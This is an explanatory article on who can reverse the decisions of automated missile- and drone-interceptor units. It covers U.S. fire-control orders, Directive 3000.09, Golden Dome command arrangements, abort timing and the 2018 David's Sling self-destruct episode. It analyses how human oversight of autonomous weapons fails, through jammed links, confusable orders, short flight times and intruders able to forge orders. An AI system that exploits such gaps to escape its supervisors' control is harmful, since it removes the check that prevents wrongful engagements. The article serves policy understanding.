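# Central override of autonomous interceptor networks: who can reverse a unit's decision, and how that authority fails

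## What is an interceptor network, and what does overriding one of its units mean?

An interceptor is a missile, drone or orbital vehicle built to destroy an incoming missile, aircraft or drone. An interceptor network connects many interceptors to radars, satellites and command posts, so that a sensor in one place can provide targeting data for a weapon in another. Attacks may arrive in large numbers and within minutes of the first warning, so designers have given computers a growing share of the work of sorting radar echoes, estimating what each object is, choosing a weapon and steering it to the target. Someone may still want to reverse one of those choices if the object turns out to be an airliner or another battery has already fired at it.

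A unit is one interceptor, or one battery with its launchers, that can make some engagement decisions itself. The central controller is the person, post or computer that directs many units and can reverse their decisions. A supervisor is a human who watches automated decisions and may intervene. Engagement authority is the power to permit an attack on a target. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) places this authority with the commander of a joint force, who may delegate it to subordinates.

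An override is any order from a superior that replaces a decision a unit has already made. A launcher that fires only on command can't be overridden in this sense, because it makes no decisions of its own. Overrides apply to units that work within delegated limits, which are the targets, areas, times and manoeuvres within which a unit may decide alone.

### One engagement, from detection to impact

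The U.S. Army divides an engagement into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. Suppose a battery guards an airfield, and its radar picks up a fast, low-flying object about 60 kilometres away that matches no flight plan.

The machine's first decision is whether a cluster of radar echoes is an object or just rain or birds. A superior has little to reverse at this point, except by ordering the radar to look elsewhere or stop transmitting. The software then links the object's successive positions into a track. Other radars may be tracking the same object, so the network has to match the tracks that belong to one aircraft. If the software merges a friendly jet with an incoming missile, every later step starts from the wrong object. A controller who sees data from several sensors can still correct the track at this stage, before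 any weapon has moved.

Identification determines whether an object is friendly or hostile. It includes classification, which establishes the object's type, such as a cruise missile, and discrimination, which separates real threats from decoys. Software can do much of this by applying rules. Under the U.S. Army's example criteria, commanders may declare an aircraft hostile if it begins to attack, appears to be in an attack posture or fails to give a friendly identification code. Ballistic missiles, which are recognizable by their trajectory, generally count as hostile. The aircraft criteria leave more room for error, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also gives no code. An override at this step probably achieves the most for the least effort, because a superior who changes the label from hostile to friendly removes the reason for every later step.

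Threat evaluation works out what the object is heading for, where it would hit and when. Weapon assignment then pairs the object with a unit, a launcher or a missile, and with a sensor if the missile needs one in flight. Both are largely geometry, and a computer does them faster than a crew. A superior may still want a different decision, perhaps because a neighbouring battery has a better shot, or because the assigned battery has four missiles left and a second raid is on its way.

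The settings determine whether a human then has to press anything to fire. Patriot and THAAD, two of the U.S. Army's ground-based missile-defence systems, both have an automatic mode, so the Army has an order that blocks automatic fire at one specified target. A superior can undo all of this until launch. The Army defines the "engage" step as running from launch to impact, so that step includes the whole flight. During the flight, guidance software corrects the interceptor's course, and a superior can intervene only if the interceptor can receive an order and act on it.

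During assessment, the crew or the system determines whether the target is gone and whether to fire again. The number of chances a superior has to override that decision depends on the method of fire. In "shoot-look-shoot", the first shot is evaluated before the next is fired, so a superior can intervene between them. In a salvo, two missiles leave different launchers almost together, which removes that chance. A ripple falls between the two, because its missiles follow one another at fixed intervals. A Patriot battery, for example, may give up the second shot of a ripple if a more urgent threat appears.

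### Veto, abort and retargeting

An override before launch is a veto. After launch, a superior can order an abort or retargeting. An abort ends the engagement by making the interceptor self-destruct, divert or return. Retargeting sends it to a different target, which is harder because the interceptor needs enough energy to get there, its seeker has to pick out the new target, and people have to identify that target and decide to attack it. To order an abort, they only have to conclude that the original decision was wrong.

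A veto is easier to enforce than an abort, largely for mechanical reasons. Before launch, the missile sits in a launcher under the battery's control, and the crew can stop it by withholding the firing signal or cutting the power. An abort command has to reach a fast-moving interceptor by radio. The interceptor needs a receiver and a way to carry out the command, and the wreckage has to come down somewhere acceptable, all before impact. The U.S. Army allows for this difficulty in its emergency order to stop firing, which covers missiles already in flight only "if technically possible".

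A veto and an abort also differ in what happens when the link breaks. A launcher that must wait for consent doesn't fire if the message never arrives, so a broken link has the same effect as a veto. But if an abort message never arrives, the interceptor continues to its target. The veto loses this advantage once a unit has standing permission to fire by itself, because the veto must then arrive in time to stop the launch.

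An override system can fail to stop a wrong engagement, called a missed abort, or it can stop a correct one, called a false abort, and may let a warhead through as a result. An abort channel that is easy to use reduces missed aborts, but it also makes it easier for a nervous supervisor or a network intruder to switch the defence off.

### Three kinds of interceptor

Most decisions about a surface-to-air missile's flight are made by the time it launches. The crew or the battery's computer has already chosen the target, but missiles differ in how much help they need to reach it. According to the U.S. Army, a Patriot missile may need support from the battery's radar during flight, while the Stinger, a small missile that a soldier can fire from the shoulder, is "fire and forget", meaning that it relies on its onboard guidance and homing after launch. The Patriot's radar support leaves a possible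 route for sending an order during flight. A Stinger gunner has no such route, so any override has to be a veto before launch.

Interceptor drones are slower than missiles, and some designs are recoverable. A recoverable drone can take off on suspicion alone, circle while a supervisor studies its camera picture, and return if the object proves harmless. Supervisors can therefore recall it as a matter of routine, which they cannot do with a missile whose motor has burnt out. Interceptor drones also vary more than any other interceptor in how much they decide after launch. A pilot may fly the drone by video link until the collision, or bring it close and leave the last stretch to image-recognition software. The drone may also search an area alone and attack whatever fits a stored description. In that case it chooses its target long after take-off, so a superior who reviewed only the launch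 would not have reviewed the choice of target.

Space-based interceptors would wait on satellites in low Earth orbit and fire at ballistic missiles, especially in the boost phase, while the rocket motor is still burning. Scoles (2026) notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that the constellation American planners have in mind does not yet exist. In the first publicly known test of the idea, in October 2026, a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three people familiar with the test who spoke to Reuters (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, Reuters via The Korea Times, 2026). Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit.

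Orbital motion makes this kind of defence expensive. An interceptor in low orbit stays within range of a given point on the ground for only about seven to ten minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*, and the boost phase lasts a few minutes at most. A defender therefore has to keep many interceptors in orbit for each one in position.

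It is less clear how much such an interceptor would decide after leaving its satellite. American officials have spoken publicly mainly about automating the network that links sensors to weapons. Given the speeds involved, the final homing would presumably have to happen on board, while the network would have to determine before release whether to fire, at what, and from which satellite. If so, overriding a space-based interceptor would in practice mean vetoing its release, with little time to do so.

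### Waiting for consent, or proceeding unless stopped

Discussions of automated weapons commonly distinguish a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, where the loop is the cycle from sensing to firing. The labels are clearest when defined by what happens if the human does nothing. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes a target but does not fire without consent. With a human on the loop, the machine fires unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, the machine fires and nobody can stop it, either because the designers provided no channel or because there is no time to use one. A single engagement can pass from one level to another. For example, a gunner who launches a Stinger missile is in the loop until the trigger pull and out of it afterwards.

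Whether units should wait for consent or proceed unless stopped depends on how reliable the link is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. As an invented example, suppose that a supervisor recognises 80 of every 100 wrong engagements and approves all the right ones, and that jamming blocks half of all messages. If units wait for consent, the supervisor mistakenly approves 20 wrong engagements, half of those approvals arrive, and 10 go ahead. If units proceed unless stopped, the supervisor sends 80 stop orders, 40 arrive, and 60 wrong engagements go ahead. Waiting for consent does worse on the right engagements, because jamming blocks half the approvals and so holds back shots that the defender needed.

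| Default | Messages that arrive | Wrong engagements that go ahead (of 100) | Right engagements lost (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for consent | 50% | 10 | 50 |
| Proceed unless stopped | 50% | 60 | 0 |
| Wait for consent | 95% | 19 | 5 |
| Proceed unless stopped | 95% | 24 | 0 |

The choice of default matters little unless the link is bad, in which case it matters a great deal. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor is equally alert under both arrangements. That is doubtful, because consenting requires an action each time, while objecting requires noticing that one is needed.

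Armies have terms for a related matter, how a higher headquarters controls a firing unit. The U.S. Army defines centralised control as requiring the unit to ask permission for each engagement, which reduces the risk to friendly aircraft. Under decentralised control, the headquarters monitors the unit and steps in only by exception, for example to prevent two batteries from firing at the same target. Decentralised control makes it more likely that a hostile missile is fired on as soon as it comes within range. Autonomous operation begins when a unit has lost voice, data link and text chat with its headquarters. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility, under the existing rules and the last orders received. A force can use different levels of control for different targets, and the Army delegates fire against rockets and small drones to the lowest level because there is no time to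 wait for distant authorisation.

Under centralised control, a battery waits for permission to fire, and under decentralised control it can proceed without asking. Both terms describe the relation between the battery's crew and their superiors, not how much the crew leaves to a computer. A crew under decentralised control may still approve every shot, while one under centralised control may let a computer do the firing once permission arrives. "Autonomous" is the word most likely to mislead, because air-defence officers use it for a human commander cut off from superiors, while roboticists use it for a machine that selects and attacks targets without a human.

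### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is the most ambitious current plan for such a network. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes it as a "system of systems" to protect the United States from aerial attack by any foe. An office under Gen. Michael Guetlein of the Space Force manages its development, and the Army Space and Missile Defense Command is the operational lead, in support of U.S. Northern Command.

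The near-term aim is narrower than the President's order. In September 2026 Guetlein said the programme would prioritise defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Decapitation here means a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, connects mostly systems the military already owns. The second, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons and new sensors and communications. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office has estimated that a system that fully carries out the order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty. Members of Congress are disputing the 2027 funding.

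Most of the first stage is therefore a problem of command and control. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*, Guetlein named it as his first task in July 2025, because the sensors and interceptors of the different services had probably never worked as one network. His deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in November 2026 that the control system had passed several tests "with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) adds that details of the tests are hard to find. Outsiders cannot tell, for instance, whether the tests included an attempt to reverse a unit's decision.

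Officials have described the human role in the system differently. Early in 2026, according to Breaking Defense, Holmes described artificial intelligence that would quickly present options to decision-makers, which sounds like a human in the loop. In August, Guetlein said that operators would be able to select the degree of automation, "from none to fully automated", and that they would want more of it as a fight sped up (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*). Under that design, the default would be a setting, and operators would tend to move it away from requiring human consent when engagements were most numerous.

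The space-based interceptors are still in a prototype competition. In April 2026 the Space Force named 12 companies with contracts worth up to $3.2 billion. They have to pass four tests, called gates. The first covers designs and components, the second and third cover building a capability for space and proving that it works there, and the fourth covers operating it as part of Golden Dome. Flight tests begin in 2027, the Arms Control Association reports. In August Guetlein, who had not yet seen the results of the first gate, expected every competitor to continue. By the end of November the Pentagon had dropped several, according to a Bloomberg News report summarised in CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX lost its place in the group writing the software that would control the armed satellites, though it is still competing on hardware.

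The Pentagon has not decided to produce any of these weapons. The January 2025 order required the architecture to include them, but Guetlein told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that "we will not produce it" if boost-phase interception from space proves unaffordable or impossible to scale up (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*, 2026). He plans to decide only after the fourth gate.

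## Who has the authority to reverse an engagement?

In the American armed forces, a joint commander with a view of the whole area usually controls what an air-defence battery shoots at, because its missiles share airspace with Air Force jets, Navy jets and helicopters. An Army commander trains the battery, decides how to employ it and answers for its soldiers. The power to reverse an engagement comes with control of fire, so the battery's own commander may have very little of it.

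### Command of the battery and control of its fire

Command of air-defence units and control of their fire both start with the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation. According to the U.S. Army, command of its air-defence units stays with Army officers, who cannot hand it to another service. Control of their fire goes to an area air defence commander. The joint force commander picks someone with plenty of air-defence forces and the communications to direct them, typically the air component commander. The area air defence commander sets the rules of engagement for air defence and, in a large theatre, may share the work with regional and sector commanders.

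Commanders can delegate engagement authority further down, to a battalion, battery, platoon or single team, and the level can differ by target, so who may stop a launch depends partly on what the target is. For example, a battery might decide for itself whether to fire at a ballistic missile but need a regional commander's permission to fire at a jet.

The joint commander controls only how the battery uses its weapons within an assigned mission, while the Army remains responsible for discipline, training and supply. To connect the two chains of command, the Army places a fire control officer next to the commander who holds engagement authority. This officer sees that headquarters' picture of the airspace, talks to the battalions by voice and data link, and helps prevent attacks on friendly aircraft. A regional commander's order to stop would probably pass through this officer.

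Under decentralised control, a superior who delegates engagement authority still monitors the units and can intervene by exception. The superior also remains responsible for the decisions, because the Army says no commander can delegate responsibility. Commanders therefore have a reason to make the decisions themselves, but the speed of an attack may push them to delegate. When an air battle intensifies, the manual allows them to pass engagement authority even to the leaders of Avenger teams, which fire short-range missiles from a vehicle.

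The authority to identify a target is separate from the authority to attack it. The highest headquarters able to manage the engagement normally keeps the authority to identify, even when it has delegated the authority to attack. It can therefore still stop a launch by relabelling the track as friendly.

### Standing rules and orders about single targets

A superior can control fire by issuing rules in advance, which the Army calls procedural control, or by tracking and identifying aircraft electronically and giving orders case by case, which it calls positive control. The most important standing rule is the weapons control status, which sets when units may fire without asking permission.

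Under "weapons free", the least restrictive status, a unit may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly, including unidentified aircraft. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority. A commander can set the status for one area, period, kind of weapon or kind of aircraft, so a battery might be weapons free against drones and weapons tight against jets at the same time.

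A commander who changes the weapons control status from free to tight withdraws permission to fire at all unidentified targets. This is quick and needs no agreement about which radar track is which, but it also protects any hostile aircraft that nobody has identified yet. It has no effect on missiles already in the air, because the status only governs when a unit may engage.

Positive control is more precise but more demanding, because an order about one aircraft is useful only if the headquarters and the battery are looking at the same track. In 2020 the Army acknowledged that its systems' differing interfaces limited how well it could network them. Patriot batteries typically operate under positive control against aircraft, receiving orders by voice and data link. Avenger crews more often identify aircraft by eye and follow the weapons control status. A regional commander who wants to protect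 a particular aircraft from an Avenger crew may therefore have to rely on having set the right rule beforehand.

### What each order does to a missile in flight

The Army's manual lists five fire control orders. "Engage" directs or authorises an attack on a target, and "cover" tells a unit to prepare to attack one, perhaps while another battery is still firing at it. The other three are orders to stop, and they differ in what a unit must do about missiles already in flight.

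| Order | What the battery must stop | Missiles already in flight | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Firing, as an emergency | The battery must prevent them from intercepting, if technically possible | Protecting friendly and neutral aircraft |
| Cease fire, or cease engagement | The firing sequence against one target, though it may keep tracking | They may continue to the target | Keeping two weapons from attacking the same target |
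| Engage hold (Patriot and THAAD only) | Automatic fire at one target | They may continue to the target | Avoiding a redundant shot while an engagement is under way |

The manual takes the first two definitions from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), which is joint doctrine and prevails over a single service's manual if the two conflict. It treats "cease fire" and "cease engagement" as two names for one order.

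Only "hold fire" is an abort. "Cease fire" and "engage hold" veto further shots but let the first missile continue, because they are usually meant to save ammunition while that missile does its work. This is far from the ordinary meaning of "cease fire". A supervisor who recognises an airliner on the screen and calls "cease fire" has, under these definitions, allowed the missile in flight to carry on. Trained crews presumably know that "hold fire" is an emergency order, "weapons hold" is a standing status and "engage hold" is a restriction on automatic mode, but the terms seem easy to confuse over a bad radio link.

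The words "if technically possible" also mean that the same order has different effects on different weapons. A battery that can send commands to its missiles in flight must do so, while a soldier who has just fired a Stinger can comply only by not firing another. The Army notes that some types of unit cannot use every order, so a regional commander needs to know what weapon a unit has before counting on an abort.

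None of the five orders redirects a missile in flight to a different target. A commander can order a unit to engage another target, but the manual has no term for retargeting. A network whose interceptors could switch targets in mid-flight would need such an order and a rule about who may give it.

### Firing in self-defence

A battery under a restrictive order can still defend itself. The Army requires commanders at every level to defend their own forces and equipment by any means needed when aircraft or missiles attack them. It treats this right of self-defence as part of all rules of engagement and weapons control procedures. "Weapons hold" explicitly includes this exception. Since the Army counts fire control orders among the rules of engagement, the exception appears to apply to "hold fire" as well.

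The self-defense exception exists because a distant headquarters may be slow, mistaken or out of contact, and the crew has only seconds. But it also lets a unit bypass a superior's restriction by concluding that it is under attack, and that conclusion may rest on the same faulty identification that the superior is trying to correct. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a friendly jet for an incoming missile.

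The right of self-defence is worded to cover a commander's forces and equipment, so it plainly applies to a missile aimed at the battery's radar. It is less clear whether a commander under "weapons hold" could invoke it against a missile aimed at an airfield several kilometres away that the battery has orders to defend. Because the right belongs to commanders, a computer in automatic mode does not have it, and fires to protect the battery only because someone has set it up to do so.

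### A disagreement about one track

In this invented example, a battery defends an airfield under "weapons tight". The regional air defence commander has delegated decisions about cruise missiles to the battery but has kept decisions about aircraft. The battery's radar picks up an object 40 kilometres away, flying low towards the airfield at 250 metres per second and transmitting no identification code. The battery commander takes it for a cruise missile. The regional commander, whose staff have tracked it on an airborne radar, believes it is a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

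The two officers disagree about what the object is, which also determines who may decide whether to engage it. The battery has engagement authority if the object is a cruise missile, and the region has it if the object is an aircraft. The region also holds identification authority here, as it normally does, so it settles the dispute. Once the region labels the track friendly, the battery may not fire. Its commander can send the region radar data and recommend another look, but cannot overrule the label.

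Suppose the battery fired before the label arrived. At an average speed of 1,000 metres per second, its missile will reach the jet after 32 seconds. If the regional commander orders "cease fire", the battery will keep its second missile in the launcher, but the first will continue towards the jet. The correct order is "hold fire", which requires the crew to stop the interception if their equipment allows it. If it does not, the jet will be lost even though the regional commander gave the crew the correct order in time.

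In a third version, the battery has not fired, and the regional commander has ordered it to hold fire. Ten kilometres out, the object turns straight towards the battery, which it would reach in 40 seconds. The battery commander now believes his soldiers are under attack. The regional commander cannot cancel his right of self-defence, but can still give him the evidence that the object is a friendly jet. The airborne radar detected it taking off, and a controller is talking to the pilot. If that convinces him, he no longer has grounds to fire. The override now depends more on evidence than on rank, so a headquarters that sends the order without the reasons has probably wasted its best chance of stopping him.

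The regional command could also be wrong. If the object is a cruise missile, a battery that waits for more evidence may lose its radar and its crew. Narrowing the self-defence exception could prevent mistaken shots, but it would also make batteries more likely to hold fire against a real missile.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Air-defence doctrine determines who may stop an engagement. A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, sets rules for building and testing weapons that select or attack targets by themselves. The Pentagon issued it in 2012, and its last publicly known update was in January 2023.

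The directive's categories roughly follow the loop labels. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with the human out of the loop, while a human-supervised one does so with an operator on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a fire-and-forget missile, attacks only targets that a human has selected. In every category, the people in charge of the weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use.

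The directive also requires testing to show that a weapon can complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, the weapon must terminate the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The Pentagon must also be able to disengage or deactivate systems that use artificial intelligence if they show unintended behaviour after deployment. A separate clause covers lost communications. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego summed up the policy as ensuring, among other things, that these weapons "allow for termination" (Gallego, 2026).

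These provisions do not specify which headquarters must be able to terminate an engagement, and they do not appear to require a way to recall every missile in flight. An operator who shuts down a misbehaving battery has deactivated it, even if two of its missiles are still in the air. A fire-and-forget missile complies without an abort channel because a human chose its target. The directive does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons but, with some exceptions, requires senior officials to review them before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

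On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that requires the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was early September (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), but it is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met it. By law the secretary of defence must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, so they may learn of a new version before the public does.

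Gallego worried that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the more basic problem is that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For example, if a crew approves an interceptor launch and the missile then picks one object out of a cluster, officials have to decide whether the crew or the missile selected the target, because the answer affects which requirements apply.

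Congress is considering its own rules. A House committee's version of the 2026 defence bill would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 but leaves it much of the detail, while a Senate panel's version is more specific, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Senate panel's rules may not pass the full Congress. The directive binds only American forces. Outside the United States, a growing number of governments and campaign groups want international regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

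In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revision of a related doctrine on how its forces choose targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV and based on a review of the document, quotes a passage that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current systems, according to the doctrine, a human initiates the action. The change would replace the supervisor's consent with a right to object, which is much less effective when the link is poor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible, since the doctrine describes a possible future and the official was describing present practice, but the reply does not specify which decisions count as critical.

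### Golden Dome's three operations centres

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for missile defence, other commands support the commander responsible for the area under attack, unless the president or the secretary of defence directs otherwise. For the continental United States, that commander is the head of U.S. Northern Command. Below that level, the arrangements for Golden Dome are still unsettled.

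In January, U.S. Northern Command (2026) announced a new headquarters, Joint Task Force-Gold, to tie the country's air and missile defences together. Air University's *Golden Dome will protect homeland, provide layered defense, leaders say* describes it as the future system's operational arm. It has about 100 people, and its commander, Lt. Gen. John Rafferty, also leads the Army Space and Missile Defense Command. He therefore holds both an Army and a joint role, which doctrine keeps apart in the case of a battery. Rafferty told reporters in October that he tries "to draw no distinction" between the two organisations, according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). That may make coordination easier, but it could also make it harder for a subordinate to tell in which role he is giving an order.

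The task force grew out of a part of U.S. Space Command that once managed every asset in the missile-defence system. Northern Command and Space Command now have to divide those assets. The task force's deputy commander, Col. Kevin Stonerook, said in October 2026 that the "clear delineation" of what his team manages "has not been completed", according to The Vanguard USA, which drew on Breaking Defense. Space-based interceptors would complicate the division. Space Command's area of responsibility begins 100 kilometres above the Earth, according to one of its officers in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Defending the Homeland*, so an orbiting interceptor would be in that area while defending another command's. The Joint Chiefs' 2017 publication is of limited help because it predates the present Space Command, created in 2019.

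Golden Dome will have three major operations centres, at Peterson and Schriever Space Force Bases in Colorado and at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. Their roles, and how much they should duplicate one another, were "still an active discussion" in October, Stonerook said. A February planning session with more than 300 participants had produced a concept of operations, according to ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*. The task force scheduled another session for the end of October to work on the centres' roles.

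The division of roles matters more for Golden Dome than for existing defences because the network is supposed to combine parts of different systems. Military Times' *Army poised to expand role in homeland defense, commander says* (2025) reports that the Army already runs command and control for the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that guard against intercontinental missiles. Rafferty said that today's air defences come in packages, each with its own sensor, interceptor and control system. Golden Dome would break up these packages so that any sensor could supply the data, the best-placed weapon could fire and a suitable control post could direct the engagement.

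In a Patriot battery, the crew know which headquarters can order them to hold fire. In a mixed engagement, a radar operator in one state might realise that the target is an airliner after a crew from another service, several states away, has already fired at it. The operator would need to know which centre can stop the missile, and the crew would need to know which order to follow if commanders at Tyndall tell them to hold fire and those at Peterson tell them to continue.

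## How does an abort order reach an interceptor in flight, and how much time does it have?

Once the right commander has decided to stop a missile, the order still has to reach it early enough for it to respond. Most of the delay comes from people noticing that something is wrong and deciding what to do. Radio transmission rarely adds much, since a signal crosses 100 kilometres in a third of a millisecond.

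### The time budget

An abort begins with evidence that the engagement is a mistake. A silent transponder may start to reply, or a second radar may show the target climbing away from the defended area. Someone has to recognise the significance of this evidence and match it to the right track and missile, and someone with authority has to decide whether to abort. The network then authenticates the order, so that an intruder cannot forge one, and transmits it. Finally, the interceptor explodes or turns away.

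All of this has to fit into the flight. If T is the time from launch to impact, the evidence helps only if it appears no later than this many seconds after launch:

T − (recognition + decision + transmission + execution)

As an invented example, suppose an interceptor flies for 40 seconds. The supervisor needs 12 seconds to recognise the mistake, and the commander needs 8 to decide. Authenticating and sending the order takes 1 second, and the interceptor takes 1 more to obey. The delays add up to 22 seconds, so evidence of the mistake must appear within 18 seconds of launch. If an airliner's transponder starts replying at second 19, the interceptor will still hit it, even though 21 seconds of flight remain.

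The table applies the same delays to other flights, including a drone that flies for 180 seconds and the missile from the earlier example that needed 32 seconds to reach a friendly jet.

| Flight time | Latest useful evidence | Share of the flight in which evidence helps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2 seconds before launch | 0% |
| 32 seconds | 10 seconds after launch | 31% |
| 40 seconds | 18 seconds after launch | 45% |
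| 180 seconds | 158 seconds after launch | 88% |

On a flight shorter than 22 seconds, only a veto can help. The other figures are somewhat generous, because a supervisor who needs 12 seconds on average will sometimes need 20. The interceptor also has to explode or turn away at a safe distance. In the 32-second example, the interceptor and the jet approach each other at 1,250 metres per second, so keeping the explosion a kilometre from the jet shortens the available time by another 0.8 seconds.

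A faster radio link would save at most a second here, while letting the supervisor abort without asking a superior could save eight. A force might therefore delegate the power to abort to a lower rank than the power to fire, though this would presumably cause more false aborts. Transmission time matters more under jamming, because the controller may have to repeat the order several times.

### What each kind of guidance allows

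A crew can stop a missile in flight only if the missile still relies on signals from the ground or can still receive commands. Whether either condition holds depends largely on how the missile finds its target.

Under command guidance, a ground radar tracks both the target and the missile, a computer calculates steering commands, and a transmitter sends them to the missile. The missile can't find the target by itself, so the crew can steer it away over the same link almost until impact. They may also have to disable the fuze, because many missiles explode when they pass close to an object, and a near miss can still bring down an airliner.

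In semi-active homing, the battery or ship points a radar beam at the target and the missile homes on the reflection. The crew can abort by switching off the beam. This requires no message to the missile, so a jammer cannot block it. A radar failure has the same effect as an abort. Without the reflection, the missile flies on unguided until it destroys itself or falls, depending on its design. If the crew waits until the last second or two, the missile may already be too close to miss. Two missiles relying on the same beam lose guidance together, so the crew cannot abort one and keep the other.

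A missile with active homing carries its own radar transmitter. If it has no data link, the crew cannot abort or redirect it after launch, and the same is true of a heat-seeking missile such as the Stinger. Many longer-range missiles with active homing also have a data link, and they fly most of the way on updates from the ground before switching on their own radar near the end. Until then, the crew can send an abort or a new target if the designers provided for such a message. Once the radar takes over, an abort works only if the receiver is still on and the software gives the order priority over radar guidance.

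An exoatmospheric kill vehicle is the part of an interceptor that separates from its rocket, homes in on a warhead in space and destroys it by collision. It steers with small thrusters and carries no explosive, so a controller could abort by ordering it to thrust sideways and miss by a few metres. These interceptors allow the most time for an abort. An intercontinental missile's midcourse phase, when its warhead coasts through space, lasts about 20 to 30 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The controller still needs a radio link to the vehicle, which may be far from the nearest ground station.

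### Drones that can come back

A supervisor can add to a drone's flight time by telling it to circle. Each minute of circling adds a minute to T, but a target flying at 50 metres per second covers three kilometres in that time. Circling is therefore most useful when the drone has taken off early or the target is slow.

Anduril, an American defence company, makes a jet-powered interceptor drone called Roadrunner that takes off vertically. Anduril says an operator can send it up to meet a suspicious object and, if there is no need to attack, bring it back to land, refuel and fly again. The company's description does not establish how reliably a drone carrying a live warhead would return from a battle in which the enemy was jamming its link.

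Recall also has an earlier deadline than abort. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone carries fuel for 10 minutes and flies out for 3. It needs 3 minutes to return, which leaves 4 for circling. Once those 4 minutes are up, the supervisor can still call off the attack, but will lose the drone and must bring it down somewhere harmless. A recall before then loses little more than fuel, unless the object was a real attacker.

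### David's Sling in July 2018

On 23 July 2018 Israel tried to abort an engagement by David's Sling, its medium-range air-defence system, during the system's first use in combat. Two SS-21 ballistic missiles with half-ton warheads had been launched from Syria, apparently as part of the civil war there, and the system calculated that they would land inside Israel. The commander had a few seconds to decide and fired two interceptors, which destroy their targets by colliding with them.

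The Syrian missiles came down about a kilometre short of the border. According to Ynetnews' *Morning sirens triggered by IDF destruction of own David's Sling interceptor*, the Israeli military decided to destroy one interceptor about 25 seconds after launch, while the other continued towards the target. But Molenda (2018) reports in *Israel Fires David's Sling in Combat for First Time* that both received the order to self-destruct after the system determined that the missiles were heading for Syrian territory.

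Israel probably ordered both interceptors to abort, but only one did. The accounts agree that one exploded. An early report, TWZ's *Israel Shoots Down Syrian Su-24 Jet*, says the other failed to respond to the destruct commands, and an update to Molenda's article says it landed in Syria after the order. Janes also reports a failed self-destruct and says the Syrian military reportedly recovered the interceptor. CSIS's *David’s Sling (Israel)* also says Israel ordered both to self-destruct, but it comes from the same think tank as Molenda's article, so it adds little independent support.

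An SS-21 flies for only 60 to 90 seconds. Assuming Israel fired 15 seconds after the Syrian launch, the SS-21s had 20 to 50 seconds of flight left when Israel decided to abort. In the 25 seconds after the interceptor's launch, people had received new evidence, recognized what it meant and made that decision. They therefore decided in time for at least one interceptor, and the failure appears to have been in carrying out the decision.

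Although the abort succeeded, the military feared that fragments would fall on towns, and rocket sirens sounded across northern Israel. Ynetnews notes that pieces of self-destructed interceptors from Iron Dome, Israel's short-range system, had landed on communities before. The safest moment to destroy an interceptor may therefore come a few seconds after the decision, once it has passed a town, but waiting uses up some of the time available for the abort.

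An initial inquiry by Israel's Air Defense Command found that the team had activated David's Sling incorrectly and that technical malfunctions had made matters worse, according to *David's Sling defense system's debut failed due to technical issues* (Shoval, 2018). The military publicly called the decision-making correct, given the nature of the threat and the short time available, but an unnamed official told Israeli television that the mistake seemed to be the decision to use the system at all. The technical findings are classified, so it is unclear whether the malfunctions involved the self-destruct mechanism.

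### Giving up the only shot

If the Syrian missiles had been heading for a town, an abort could have led to deaths. A commander therefore has to weigh the chance that the target is harmless against the harm it would do if it is not.

Suppose the target is either an airliner with 200 people aboard or a cruise missile that would kill 20, and the interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying either one. These numbers are invented. If the battery has no time for another shot, aborting saves lives on average when the chance that the target is an airliner exceeds 9%.

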